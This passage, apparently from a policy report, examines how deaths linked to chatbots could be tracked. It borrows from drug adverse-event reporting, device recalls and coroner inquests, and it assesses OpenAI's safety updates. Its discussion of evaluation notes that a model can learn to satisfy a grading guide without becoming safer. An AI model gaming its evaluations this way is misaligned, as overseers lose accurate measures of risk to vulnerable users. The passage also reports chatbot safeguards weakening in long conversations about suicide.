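Suicidal thoughts make up 2% of the reports about drug A (40 ÷ 2,000) and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). The PRR is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4. Drug A easily meets a widely used screening rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, under which a drug needs a closer look if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a standard statistical test (a chi-squared value of at least 4) suggests that the excess is more than chance.

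But the ratio can change a lot even when the drug's risk hasn't. Suppose drug A also causes nausea, and patients file 8,000 more reports about that. The same 40 reports of suicidal thoughts are now 0.4% of the total, and the PRR drops to 0.8. Suppose instead that newspapers cover the original 40 cases and readers report 60 more from past years. The PRR rises to 9.7.

More basically, nobody can turn raw counts into a rate without knowing how many people took the drug. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts* (2024) gives UK figures of 28 reports of suicidal and self-injurious behaviour for semaglutide and 23 for liraglutide, both weight-loss and diabetes drugs. A patient cannot tell from those figures alone which drug is riskier, or whether either is risky at all.

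Most harms also go unreported. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of drug reactions reported with the number researchers found by looking for them. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which is too wide to correct a count with confidence. For example, 28 reports would mean about 156 actual cases if 82% went unreported, but 1,400 if 98% did.

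Deaths linked to chatbots may well be under-reported more than deaths linked to drugs. A doctor who prescribes a drug often learns both that the patient took it and that the patient died. A chatbot company has the conversations but may never learn that the user died, and the family, who do know, may be unable to open the account. WHO's *Suicide data* notes that officials misclassify some suicides, most often as deaths of undetermined intent but also as accidents.

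A collection of lawsuits also lacks the comparison group that the PRR requires. People rarely sue over minor complaints, so analysts would have few ordinary reports to compare the deaths with. A shared database that recorded the model version would let analysts check, for example, whether the Raines' lawyers are right that GPT-4o is worse than other models, although the publicity about GPT-4o would itself attract reports.

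### How many users would die anyway

Drug safety researchers often compare the number of deaths they observe with the number they would expect if the drug had no effect on the death rate. The earlier rough figure of 70,000 suicides a year among 700 million ChatGPT users was an expected number, calculated by multiplying the number of users by the ordinary suicide rate. Newer figures give a higher expected number.

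OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). The worldwide suicide rate in 2021 was 8.9 per 100,000 people, as IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports from WHO estimates. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide:

1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800 deaths a year

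That is about 290 people a day who would die by suicide within a week of using ChatGPT.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and none is quite true. One is that every user is a different person, but Radar Digital points out that OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged that people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once. If the 1.2 billion users were 900 million people, the expected number of suicides would fall to about 80,000. Another assumption is that users have the world's average suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000. Their true rate may be somewhat higher, because small children lower the world average and rarely use chatbots. For 1.2 billion people at the 2024 US rate, which KFF's *Suicide Deaths* puts at 13.7 per 100,000, the expected number would be about 164,000.

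The hardest assumption to check is that ChatGPT's users were no more or less likely than other people to be suicidal before they opened the app. Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication. People who take antidepressants have a higher suicide rate than people who don't, partly because depression is the reason they take them. If lonely or desperate people turn to ChatGPT at night because nobody else is awake, more of its users will die than the calculation predicts, even if every reply is perfect.

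Even the world total is uncertain. WHO has good death records for only 86 of the 183 countries it covers and has to model the numbers for the rest, which account for about 61% of suicides. It estimates 727,000 deaths for 2021, while another published estimate is 746,000, with a range from 692,000 to 800,000, or about 7% either way. A 7% error in the expected number of deaths among ChatGPT users is about 7,500 people, so nobody could tell from this comparison whether the chatbot was causing or preventing several thousand suicides a year.

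The observed number is missing, and the roughly 80 lawsuits counted by October 2026 are not a substitute for it. To get it, researchers would have to match accounts with death records. The US would be a reasonable place to start, because its records are good. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional figure of 48,789 suicides in 2025. If a quarter of Americans used ChatGPT every week (an assumption for illustration), about 12,200 of the people who died would have used it in their last week by coincidence alone. A matching study could show whether the real number was higher, but it would require access to very private data.

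With about 290 expected deaths a day, one more suicide by a ChatGPT user is almost no evidence that the chatbot raises the suicide rate. A few reports can be strong evidence when the event is rare. If researchers expected only 0.1 cases of an unusual disease among a drug's users and found three, the probability of this happening by chance would be about one in 6,500, so three case reports would be enough to cause alarm.

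A developer can still learn a lot about its product from one suicide. If the log shows that a safety filter stopped working after 200 messages, the developer knows the filter can fail that way without needing statistics about suicide. But the developer cannot tell from the log how often the filter fails, or whether the person would have lived if it had worked.

### OpenAI's estimate of users at risk

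In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders cannot work out this figure for themselves. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users appear in more than one group.

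At the world suicide rate, about 1,370 of 800 million people would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had shown explicit signs to ChatGPT that week, nearly 900 users would have shown such signs for each one who died. So readers should not conclude that staff could have predicted a death just because a company discloses that its system had flagged the user. They would also need to know what the user wrote and how the system responded.

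OpenAI warned that the 0.15% figure could change a good deal as its methods improved, because small errors matter when measuring something rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million users are discussing suicidal plans. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of the other 999,000 users, it adds about 600 false alarms. The company would then report 1,500 users, or 0.15%, when the true figure was 0.10%. The estimate would instead be too low if the detector missed more people than it wrongly flagged.

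The estimate also counts users in danger regardless of how ChatGPT replied to them. OpenAI reported in the same post that its newer model gave fewer undesirable replies, but for real conversations the company published only percentage reductions. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate how many of the 1.2 million received an undesirable reply.

### Suicidal thoughts and the GLP-1 drugs

Regulators recently had to decide what to say publicly about a suspected link between very popular drugs and suicidal thoughts. GLP-1 receptor agonists, such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), treat type 2 diabetes and obesity. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a review after Iceland's medicines agency sent it case reports of suicidal thoughts and thoughts of self-injury in people taking semaglutide or liraglutide. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *No evidence of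 causal link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicide*, the EMA said at the time that it was not yet clear whether the medicines were responsible.

The FDA and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also began investigating that month. Reuters searched the FDA's public database in 2023 and found 265 reports since 2010 of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in patients taking these or similar drugs, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The number had the same faults as any other count of reports, however worrying it sounded.

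In November 2023 the EMA asked the manufacturers for more data. In January 2024 the FDA published a preliminary finding that clinical trials showed no link, but each trial had so few cases that the agency remained quite uncertain. That April the EMA's committee, which had also examined two studies of electronic health records, concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link and that the drugs' product information needed no change. The MHRA later came to a similar view.

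The FDA continued investigating because pooling the trials could reduce the uncertainty it had acknowledged. It combined 91 trials in which 60,338 patients took a GLP-1 drug and 47,572 took a placebo, for a total of 107,910. It found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also compared the insurance records of about 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with those of 1.08 million who had started a different type of diabetes drug. Rates of intentional self-harm were no higher in the GLP-1 group after the agency adjusted for other differences between the patients.

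On 13 January 2026, the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs, Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound. The drugs had carried that warning since their approval because of experience with older weight-loss medicines, not because of the 2023 reports.

Publishing the suspicion probably caused some patients to worry for two and a half years about a danger that the evidence does not support, and it may have led some to stop a treatment that was helping them. But trials of weight-loss drugs have often excluded people with recent severe depression, so the pooled result is least reliable for the patients doctors worry about most. Still, the FDA told readers in 2024 how uncertain it was, and it opened the 2026 notice by naming the earlier statement it was updating. OpenAI did not point readers to its earlier statement when it changed its policy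 on police referrals.

The FDA could correct the record because it had comparison groups. Chatbot companies have no placebo trials, but they often release a new model to some users before others. If they chose those users at random, researchers could compare the two groups. Deaths would still be hard to study. With 10 million users in each group for a month, researchers would expect about 74 suicides in each, and they could reliably distinguish a difference from chance only if it was about half that number or more. They would also have to find out which users had died. Comparing the rate of harmful replies would be much easier, since the company already has the conversations.

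### A case report for a chatbot death

The table below fills in the main fields of the drug format for the imaginary chatbot death in the earlier sample statement, where a safety filter read only a user's latest 20 messages. The company has just learned of the death and does not yet know about the fault in the filter.

| Field in the drug format | Entry | Does the field carry over? |
|---|---|---|
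| Dates | Company learned of the death on 2 April; filed on 14 April | Yes |
| Reporter | The user's sister | Yes |
| Patient | Woman in her twenties | Yes |
| Medical history | Depression, according to her sister; no records yet | Yes |
| Event | Suicide in March | Yes |
| Cause of death and autopsy | Official finding not yet available | Yes |
| Suspect product | The company's chatbot, phone app | Yes |
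| Batch number | Version 4.2, with its instructions, filter settings and memory | Only with changes |
| Dose | 61 hours in total between October and March; longest conversation 340 messages | Poorly |
| Dates of use | October to March; last message on the day she died | Yes |
| Reason for use | Recipes at first, later her low mood | Only with changes |
| Other drugs | An antidepressant; another company's chatbot | Only with changes |
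| Effect of stopping and restarting | None possible | No |
| Test results | Company is rerunning the conversation on version 4.2 | Only with changes |
| Reporter's view of the cause | The chatbot contributed | Yes |
| Company's view of the cause | Conditional; more data to come | Yes |
| Narrative | A crisis message appeared early in the conversation and then stopped; the company is investigating why | Yes |

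"Dose" is the worst fit, because a thousand messages about recipes may matter less than ten about despair. The number of messages is still worth recording, since OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. "Reason for use" is also awkward. A doctor prescribes a tablet for a particular condition, but a user may open a chatbot for help with dinner and still be talking to it hours later about something else.

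After a user's death, investigators can send the same messages to the same version of the chatbot a hundred times and count how often it replies badly. This would show whether the failure was a fluke, but not how the replies affected the user. Drug companies have no equivalent test, because investigators can't give a drug again to someone who has died.

The drug report form also has no place for what the company could have seen before the death. The maker of an antidepressant cannot watch a patient get worse, but a chatbot company's filters may have flagged messages as the user sent them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the most important facts were that staff had seen a flagged account and decided not to call the police. A chatbot version of the form would need fields for each flag, when it appeared, and what the system or a person did next.

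If a regulator published this report the way drug databases have usually published theirs, outsiders would see most of the rows but not the narrative. They would learn that a woman in her twenties had died after using version 4.2, but not the most useful thing in the report, the observation that the crisis message had stopped appearing. That observation is about the chatbot's behaviour and includes nothing she wrote. The company could publish it and leave out her age, medical history and month of death, any of which might help a local reader identify her.

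## Saying what failed and what was fixed: medical devices

US medical device makers file reports much like those for drugs, but the FDA also publishes the narrative. If the imaginary chatbot were a device, engineers at other companies could read about its missing crisis message. Device makers must also tell the FDA what they found when they examined the product and what they did about it.

### What a US device maker has to report

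A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it has information reasonably suggesting that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "caused or contributed" broadly, to include any device that "may have been a factor" in the harm, whether through a malfunction, poor design, bad labelling or a mistake by the user. A device maker in OpenAI's position could point out that Luca Walker had told ChatGPT his questions were for research, but it would probably still have to file a report.

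The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause a death or serious injury the next time. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or "otherwise perform as intended". OpenAI used nearly the same phrase in August 2025, when it wrote that there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". Under a rule like this one, the company would have had to report each of the dangerous moments without waiting for a death.

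Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report an event, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a page of the eCFR, the US government's online rulebook. The period starts when any employee learns of the event from any source, which could include a lawsuit. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports.

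The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The FDA expects it to report anything it could find out by testing the device. Under the same standard, a company that could rerun a conversation on the same version of its chatbot would have to find out how that version behaved. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* requires a summary of the evaluation if the company got the device back and examined it. A company that did no evaluation has to explain why.

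The manufacturer reports its findings in codes as well as text. The codes record what went wrong, how the company examined the device, what it found and what it concluded. For the imaginary filter, they might stand for "safety alert stopped", "reran long conversations", "filter reads only the latest 20 messages" and "design fault". Standard codes let an analyst search for the same kind of fault across many manufacturers, which is hard to do with blog posts.

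### What the public database shows and what it has missed

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports each year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Its public database, MAUDE, gives the model and lot numbers, a description of the event and the manufacturer's account of its evaluation. The agency planned to fold MAUDE into its new AEMS system by the end of May 2026. The FDA removes anything that would identify the patient, the person who reported the event or the hospital. It also removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A chatbot company would probably argue that this covers its hidden instructions and filter thresholds. The public might then learn that a filter had failed but not what threshold it was set to.

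Manufacturers have often missed the deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers had filed 71% of them on time and about 600,000 late, including 1,004 of the 13,587 reports of deaths. Two-thirds of the late reports were more than six months old. The headline figure of more than 1.2 million in the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies seem able to meet the deadline.

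Other reports are misfiled or contain little information. *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration*, a study that used language software to search the reports' text, found that about 17% of events in which the patient died were filed under a category other than death. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million events reported from 2015 to 2019. Only 215 of those reports were filed under codes for products that are themselves software, so a chatbot company will find few close precedents in the database.

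The worst failure was the FDA's. From 1997 to 2019 it let some manufacturers send spreadsheets of well-known problems instead of individual reports, and for most of that time it kept the spreadsheets out of the public database. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former officials said the aim was to cut paperwork. Staff were reading thousands of nearly identical reports a month, and a spreadsheet made a sudden rise in problems easier to notice.

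But outsiders could no longer notice a problem. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched the public database after a surgical stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. The FDA began a review of stapler safety soon after KFF Health News published its investigation. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old reports. The agency said it had not published them earlier because their format did not fit the public database.

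The FDA also exempted makers of pelvic mesh from filing a separate report for each injury alleged in a lawsuit. A company could file one public "injury" report and attach a spreadsheet, which in one case listed 1,175 patients. If AI companies had the same exemption, all the suits against OpenAI might appear in a public database as a single case.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sets shorter deadlines. Under Article 87, a manufacturer has 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days if somebody has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly declined, and 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

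Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. For a chatbot, that might be a rise in the share of crisis conversations in which no helpline appears.

Under Article 89, the manufacturer must investigate without delay. During the investigation, it must tell the regulator before altering the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A chatbot company under that rule would have good reason to save the old version before installing a new one.

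If the manufacturer acts to reduce the risk, it must send users a field safety notice that explains the problem clearly and "without understating the level of risk". The regulator sees a draft first, except in urgent cases. American companies send similar letters, usually headed "urgent medical device correction". The eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* also requires them to report to the FDA any correction they make to reduce a risk to health.

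A useful notice has six parts:

1. the affected product and version, described precisely enough for users to check their own;
2. the fault;
3. the hazard, meaning what the fault could do to a person;
4. the harm reported so far;
5. what users should do now;
6. what the manufacturer is doing, and when the remedy will arrive.

Article 89 does not expressly require a count of injuries, but manufacturers often publish one.

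### An insulin pump app that needed two fixes

Tandem Diabetes Care makes an insulin pump, the t:slim X2, and a phone app, t:connect, that displays the pump's readings and can partly control the pump. On 12 February 2024 the company released version 2.7 of the iPhone app. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* reports that a software fault could make the app crash, after which the phone would automatically restart it. As this repeated, the app communicated with the pump over Bluetooth so much that the pump's battery could run down early. The pump would then stop delivering insulin, and the user's blood sugar could rise to a life-threatening level.

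Tandem began the recall on 18 March and wrote to all affected customers on 26 March. Nobody had to return a pump. The company asked users to install version 2.7.1 and told them where in the app to find the version number. It also advised them to charge the pump before going to sleep and to carry backup insulin supplies. By 15 April there had been 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the US, or about 380 for every reported injury.

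Anyone who makes a medical device that works with a phone could read the FDA's page and test whether a crashing app drains their own product's battery, even though the FDA does not explain there why this app crashed.

On 9 August, Tandem emailed customers to say that some pumps were still losing power after the update to 2.7.1. In its public announcement three days later, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) counted 107 confirmed adverse events, two hospitalisations and no deaths. That was fewer than the 224 injuries reported four months earlier, in April, probably because Tandem was counting only confirmed high blood sugar and events that required medical treatment. Neither Tandem nor the FDA reconciled the two numbers. Tandem released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, 147 days after it had told customers to install 2.7.1.

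### A recall with a count of deaths

A manufacturer can publish a count of deaths without admitting that it caused them. In November 2025, Abbott warned people with diabetes that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings. A user who trusted these readings might eat too much carbohydrate or skip a dose of insulin. In its letter to customers, Abbott reported that, as of 14 November, there had been 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide "potentially associated with this issue".

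In its public announcement, Abbott added that 57 of the severe events and none of the deaths had occurred in the US. It traced the affected sensors to one production line, which had made about 3 million sensors sold in the US. It estimated that half of these had already expired or been used. That is about one reported severe event for every 26,000 expired or used sensors. The true rate was probably higher, since many events go unreported, but Abbott published both numbers needed for a rough estimate. Users could check their sensor's serial number on a website and request a free replacement.

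The public count of serious injuries also rose. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 by 7 January 2026, while the number of deaths remained at seven. None of these figures identifies anyone who died.

### OpenAI's August 2025 post as a field safety notice

OpenAI had no duty to issue a notice like Tandem's or Abbott's, because ChatGPT is not regulated as a medical device. In both the US and the EU, that status depends largely on whether the maker intends the software for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant. The company acknowledged in August 2025 that people also used it for life advice and support, but customers' use alone does not make a product a medical device. Regulators would treat a chatbot differently if it were sold as a treatment for depression.

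The table below rearranges what OpenAI wrote on the day the Raines sued.

| Item in the notice | What OpenAI's post contains |
|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT |
| Affected versions | Blank |
| Dates affected | Blank |
| Fault | Safety training may degrade in long conversations; filters sometimes underrate the severity of content |
| When it happens | After "many messages over a long period of time"; no figure |
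| Hazard | Someone who has expressed suicidal intent may receive an answer that breaks ChatGPT's rules; the possible injury is left unstated |
| Harm reported so far | "Recent heartbreaking cases"; number blank |
| What users should do | Blank |
| Remedy | Stronger safeguards in long conversations; adjusted filter thresholds |
| Fixed version and date | Blank |

OpenAI may not have known on 26 August exactly which versions had the fault, but it could have written "all current versions" until it knew more. The number of deaths would also have been uncertain, but OpenAI could have used Abbott's wording, "potentially associated".

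The most important omission that day was advice to users. People in distress were having long conversations with ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI could have told families not to assume that it would keep directing someone to help. More specific advice would have required care. For example, telling users to start a new chat might have left ChatGPT without the earlier warning signs, and OpenAI said in the same post that it was still researching how to respond well across several conversations.

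Such a warning could teach some users how to wear down the safeguards, but OpenAI had already taken that risk when it described the weakness publicly without giving families any advice.

### Did the October 2025 update work?

Two months later, OpenAI published much better evidence. It had tested two versions of GPT-5, from 15 August and October, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automated grader judged whether each reply met the company's standard. Clinicians also compared the October version's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

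| Subject of the conversation | August GPT-5: replies meeting the standard | October GPT-5: replies meeting the standard | Clinicians' finding: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer (630 replies) |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer (677 replies) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer (507 replies) |

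On suicide and self-harm, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large across more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI said it had deliberately chosen conversations likely to go wrong, so the 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT mishandles ordinary conversations about suicide.

The way OpenAI chose the test conversations could still have made the update look better than it was. If staff picked conversations that the August version had handled badly, almost any other model would tend to do better on them, even one that was no safer overall. OpenAI did not say in the post which model it had used to select the conversations. It also used the same written guides to good and bad replies to both train and test the model. A model can learn to satisfy a guide without becoming safer in ways the guide doesn't cover.

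The clinicians' ratings provide a partial check on the automated grader, and they show a smaller improvement. The grader found that failures in conversations about psychosis and mania fell by 89% between August and October, from 73% to 8%. Clinicians found only a 39% reduction compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the improvement over GPT-4o should have been the larger one. The clinicians may have rated a different set of conversations, or the grader may have scored the new model more leniently than they did. OpenAI did not say in the post how often the grader and the clinicians agreed.

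The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. The significance of that depends on how many replies they rejected. If two clinicians each rejected half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, but if each rejected only a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than guessing. OpenAI called the agreement fair and did not report the share rejected. Random disagreement usually hides a real improvement rather than creating a false one, so bias is a bigger worry, and OpenAI did not state in its post whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

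For real conversations, OpenAI gave only percentage reductions, of 65% to 80%. In its report *ChatGPT*, the German technology site heise online took this to mean that more than 20% of replies still fell short, but nobody can calculate that share without the starting rate.

### The May 2026 update

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, gave some of the detail about long conversations that the company had promised in April. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to notice danger that becomes clear only gradually. It had also added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs, written by another model, that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. The summaries address the problem of separate chats, which OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was researching.

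OpenAI reported that safe replies in its hardest long-conversation tests had improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively.

Unlike in October, OpenAI gave no before-and-after rates for these tests, but the reported improvement implies a minimum failure rate. If the share of safe replies rose by half, it started at no more than two-thirds, since otherwise it would now exceed 100%. Before the update, ChatGPT must therefore have failed to give the intended safe reply in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, ChatGPT must have failed in at least half.

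Those figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October statement that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a different set of challenging long conversations. The tests probably measured different things, since the May set concentrated on ambiguous requests that looked dangerous only given earlier messages. A reader who had seen only the October figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

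The safety summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could result from nearly every summary scoring 4 or 5, or from about one in six scoring 1 and the rest scoring 5. The second possibility would be alarming in a system that alerts ChatGPT to people who may be in danger. OpenAI would have to publish the distribution of scores to show which is closer to the truth. It did report a useful check for overcaution, which found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

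### What an outsider would need to verify a fix

An independent laboratory with fewer resources than OpenAI could check the October result. If the failure rate really fell from 23% to 9%, about 100 difficult conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would cost little, but the laboratory would need things that only the company can provide.

Researchers would need both versions as complete services, with the filters, hidden instructions and memory that real users had. A researcher who tested only the underlying model might blame it for a reply that a filter would have blocked. The company would also have to explain how it chose its test conversations, and share its grading guide and a sample of graded replies. Clinicians outside the company could then grade the same replies without knowing which version produced them.

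OpenAI has reasonable grounds not to publish all of its test conversations, because some would show users how to get past the safeguards, and developers might train their models to pass those particular tests. It could give the full set to vetted researchers and let them write new conversations of the same kind. If the new version of the model did well on the company's conversations but badly on the researchers', the fix would be narrower than it looked.

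The company would still have to measure failures again after release, as Tandem's experience shows. Tandem's customers' pumps kept running out of power, so they could tell that version 2.7.1 had not solved the problem. Someone in a crisis is much less likely to notice or report a missing helpline number, so a chatbot company has to look for those failures itself.

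## Findings by an independent investigator: the coroner inquest

Drug and device makers write the official reports on their own products. But in an inquest, someone with no stake in the product decides what happened, mostly in public. Coroners in England and Wales have already heard evidence about conversations people had with ChatGPT shortly before they died.

### What an inquest decides

A coroner investigates deaths that were violent or unnatural, that have no known cause, or that happened in custody. The inquest is the hearing at which the coroner, occasionally with a jury, determines who the person was and when, where and how they died. The coroner decides on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a finding must be more likely than not.

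In the 2023 case *Dove*, the Court of Appeal held that a coroner investigating how someone died by suicide may examine factors that contributed to a decline in the person's mental health and consider whether they helped to cause the death. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) cites the ruling as a reason to examine young people's online activity. The same reasoning could apply to months of conversation with a chatbot.

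Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a coroner may not word a conclusion so that it appears to settle anyone's civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. A coroner could therefore find that a chatbot's replies contributed to a death, but not that the company was negligent. This makes it somewhat easier for a company to be candid than in a lawsuit, but a family can still use evidence from the inquest in a later claim.

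Close relatives are "interested persons", who can see the evidence and question witnesses. So is anyone whose act or omission may have contributed to the death, which could include a technology company. A coroner can issue a Schedule 5 notice ordering people to testify or hand over documents, and can fine those who ignore it up to £1,000. A fine that small would not deter a large company, and coroners have little power to compel people or companies abroad.

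### From a concern to a published reply

A coroner must write a prevention of future deaths report if the investigation has raised a concern that others could die and the coroner believes somebody should act to reduce the risk. *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), guidance from the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroner service, explains both conditions. The concern has to meet only "a relatively low threshold", and the danger need not have played any part in the death under investigation. Whether somebody should act is more a matter of opinion, so two coroners can reach opposite answers on the same facts without either being wrong. A coroner may also consider whether the report's recipient is realistically likely to do anything.

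The Chief Coroner's template, *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, suggests no more than 500 words on the circumstances of the death and 250 on the concerns. Under the guidance, the coroner should use moderate, neutral language and may not prescribe a remedy. For the imaginary chatbot whose filter read only the latest 20 messages, a coroner could write that the crisis message had stopped appearing while the user was still in danger. The coroner could also suggest that the company review the filter, but not that it make the filter read the whole conversation. This limit suits software well because a coroner with no engineers could easily order a bad fix.

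Coroners normally send the report within 10 working days of the end of the inquest, to someone senior enough to act on it. They can also send copies to anyone else who might find it useful, so a coroner worried about one chatbot could send the report to every other chatbot company.

The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. A letter that only offered condolences and said the company was working with experts would not meet that standard.

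But nobody can enforce the duty to reply. The coroner has no power to ask for a better reply if the first is vague, and according to the guidance, chasing a missing one would exceed the coroner's powers. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* states that the coroner does not assess whether a reply is adequate. The remaining pressure is publicity. The judiciary keeps a public list of organisations that fail to reply and updates it twice a year.

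The Chief Coroner publishes most reports and replies, after removing private details and information that could help someone cause a death. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (April 2026) gives a good reason for publishing them, which is that readers can spot themes across cases and hold organisations to their promises. Under the policy, she might withhold a reply that attacks the coroner's decision to write the report. Yet the guidance tells recipients who believe a report rests on a misunderstanding to say so in their reply. If an AI company had a sound technical objection, readers might see the coroner's concern but not the company's reply, unless they asked the coroner's office for a copy.

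### How often recipients reply

Coroners wrote 550 of these reports in 2023, up about a third from 418 in 2022, according to Deka Chambers' *Prevention of Future Death Reports* (2025).

Many coroners' reports seem to go unanswered. France and colleagues studied reports about medicines from 2013 to 2022 and found that 630 of the 1,245 expected replies (51%) were not on the judiciary's website. Some recipients may have replied without the letter reaching the site. The study also predates the public list of non-responders, which began in 2025 and may have led to more replies. It is harder to establish whether recipients do what they promise, because no one is responsible for checking.

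Finding related reports has been difficult too. Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, used a language model to read all 4,249 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023. The software found 62 reports from 2015 onwards about suicides by people aged 18 or under. Staff at the Office for National Statistics had searched by hand and found 37. Three clinicians checked a sample and agreed with the software 91% of the time, so it probably found cases that the statisticians had missed.

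Over the full period, the software found 72 such reports, and only four raised concerns about internet content or controls. The clinicians did not check how the software sorted the concerns, so four is approximate, but coroners clearly wrote mostly about health services. Newer reports are easier to find because the judiciary has published their full text on searchable web pages since January 2023.

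### Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. Her family found that she had viewed a large amount of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. The inquest took place in September 2022, nearly five years later.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, had far more material to examine than police could have read on a screen. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, of which around 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. But The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, reports that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Pinterest supplied only 10 to 15% of the content she had viewed and withheld the rest, citing data protection and privacy law.

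Pinterest and Meta sent executives to London, where the family's lawyer questioned them in public. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone of Meta defended many of the posts as safe for teenagers, but conceded that some had broken Instagram's rules. Neither company would have been likely to volunteer these answers in a press statement. Other platforms could learn from Lagone's answer in particular, because it showed that part of the problem was posts the rules allowed, which better enforcement would not have removed.

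Walker concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content" (The Star, *Bereaved UK father criticises social media firms' response to tragedy*, 2023). He found that the material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. He then sent a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, Twitter and the British government, in which he raised the lack of age checks, the absence of separate services for adults and children, and algorithms that showed users harmful posts they had not asked for. He also recommended that the government consider specific reforms, which the 2026 guidance does not allow.

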